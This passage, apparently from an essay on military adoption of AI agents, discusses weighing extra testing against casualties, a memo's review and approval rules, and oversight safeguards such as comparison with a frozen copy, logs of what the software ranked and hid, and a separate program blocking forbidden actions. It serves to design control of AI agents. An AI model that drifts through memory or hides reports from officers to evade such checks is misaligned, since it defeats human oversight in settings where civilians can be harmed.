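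Whether to delay fielding a system for more testing depends on what the tests are likely to find. In an invented example, a new system would save two soldiers' lives a month, and another month of tests has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people. Waiting would mean two more deaths but prevent an average of three, so the tests are worthwhile. If the chance of finding the fault is only 5 per cent, waiting would prevent an average of 1.5 deaths, and the force should field the system now. In practice nobody knows these figures in advance, and fielding early may save soldiers while the fault kills civilians.

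Two of the memo's rules would work badly for agents. The first bars services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Engineers usually know when they have made such a change to ordinary equipment, but an agent can change through its memory without anyone intending it. The weekly comparison with a frozen copy could reveal such changes and prompt a new review. The second rule requires officials to accept test results from other services. This saves time when two units use identical radars, but two headquarters may connect the same agent to different databases and so need separate tests.

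The memo's time-limited approvals would suit agents well. A brigade could start using the software this month in a narrow role, and testers could widen that role as results came in. During the first weeks, the software might be allowed to move reports up the staff's usual list but not to hide any. Officers would get its warnings at once, and a ranking mistake couldn't remove a report about a school from the list, though a busy officer might not read far enough to see it.

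Several other safeguards would take almost none of an officer's time in battle. The display can show the date of each observation, and the software can log what it ranked and hid. A separate program can block a forbidden action in a fraction of a second. Computers can run the repeated rankings and the comparison with the frozen copy overnight, but people have to prepare the cases and investigate any differences.

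Tracing an agent's sources by hand, getting a new photograph or asking a second officer for an independent judgement can take minutes or hours, so a headquarters would have to reserve these checks mostly for planned strikes.
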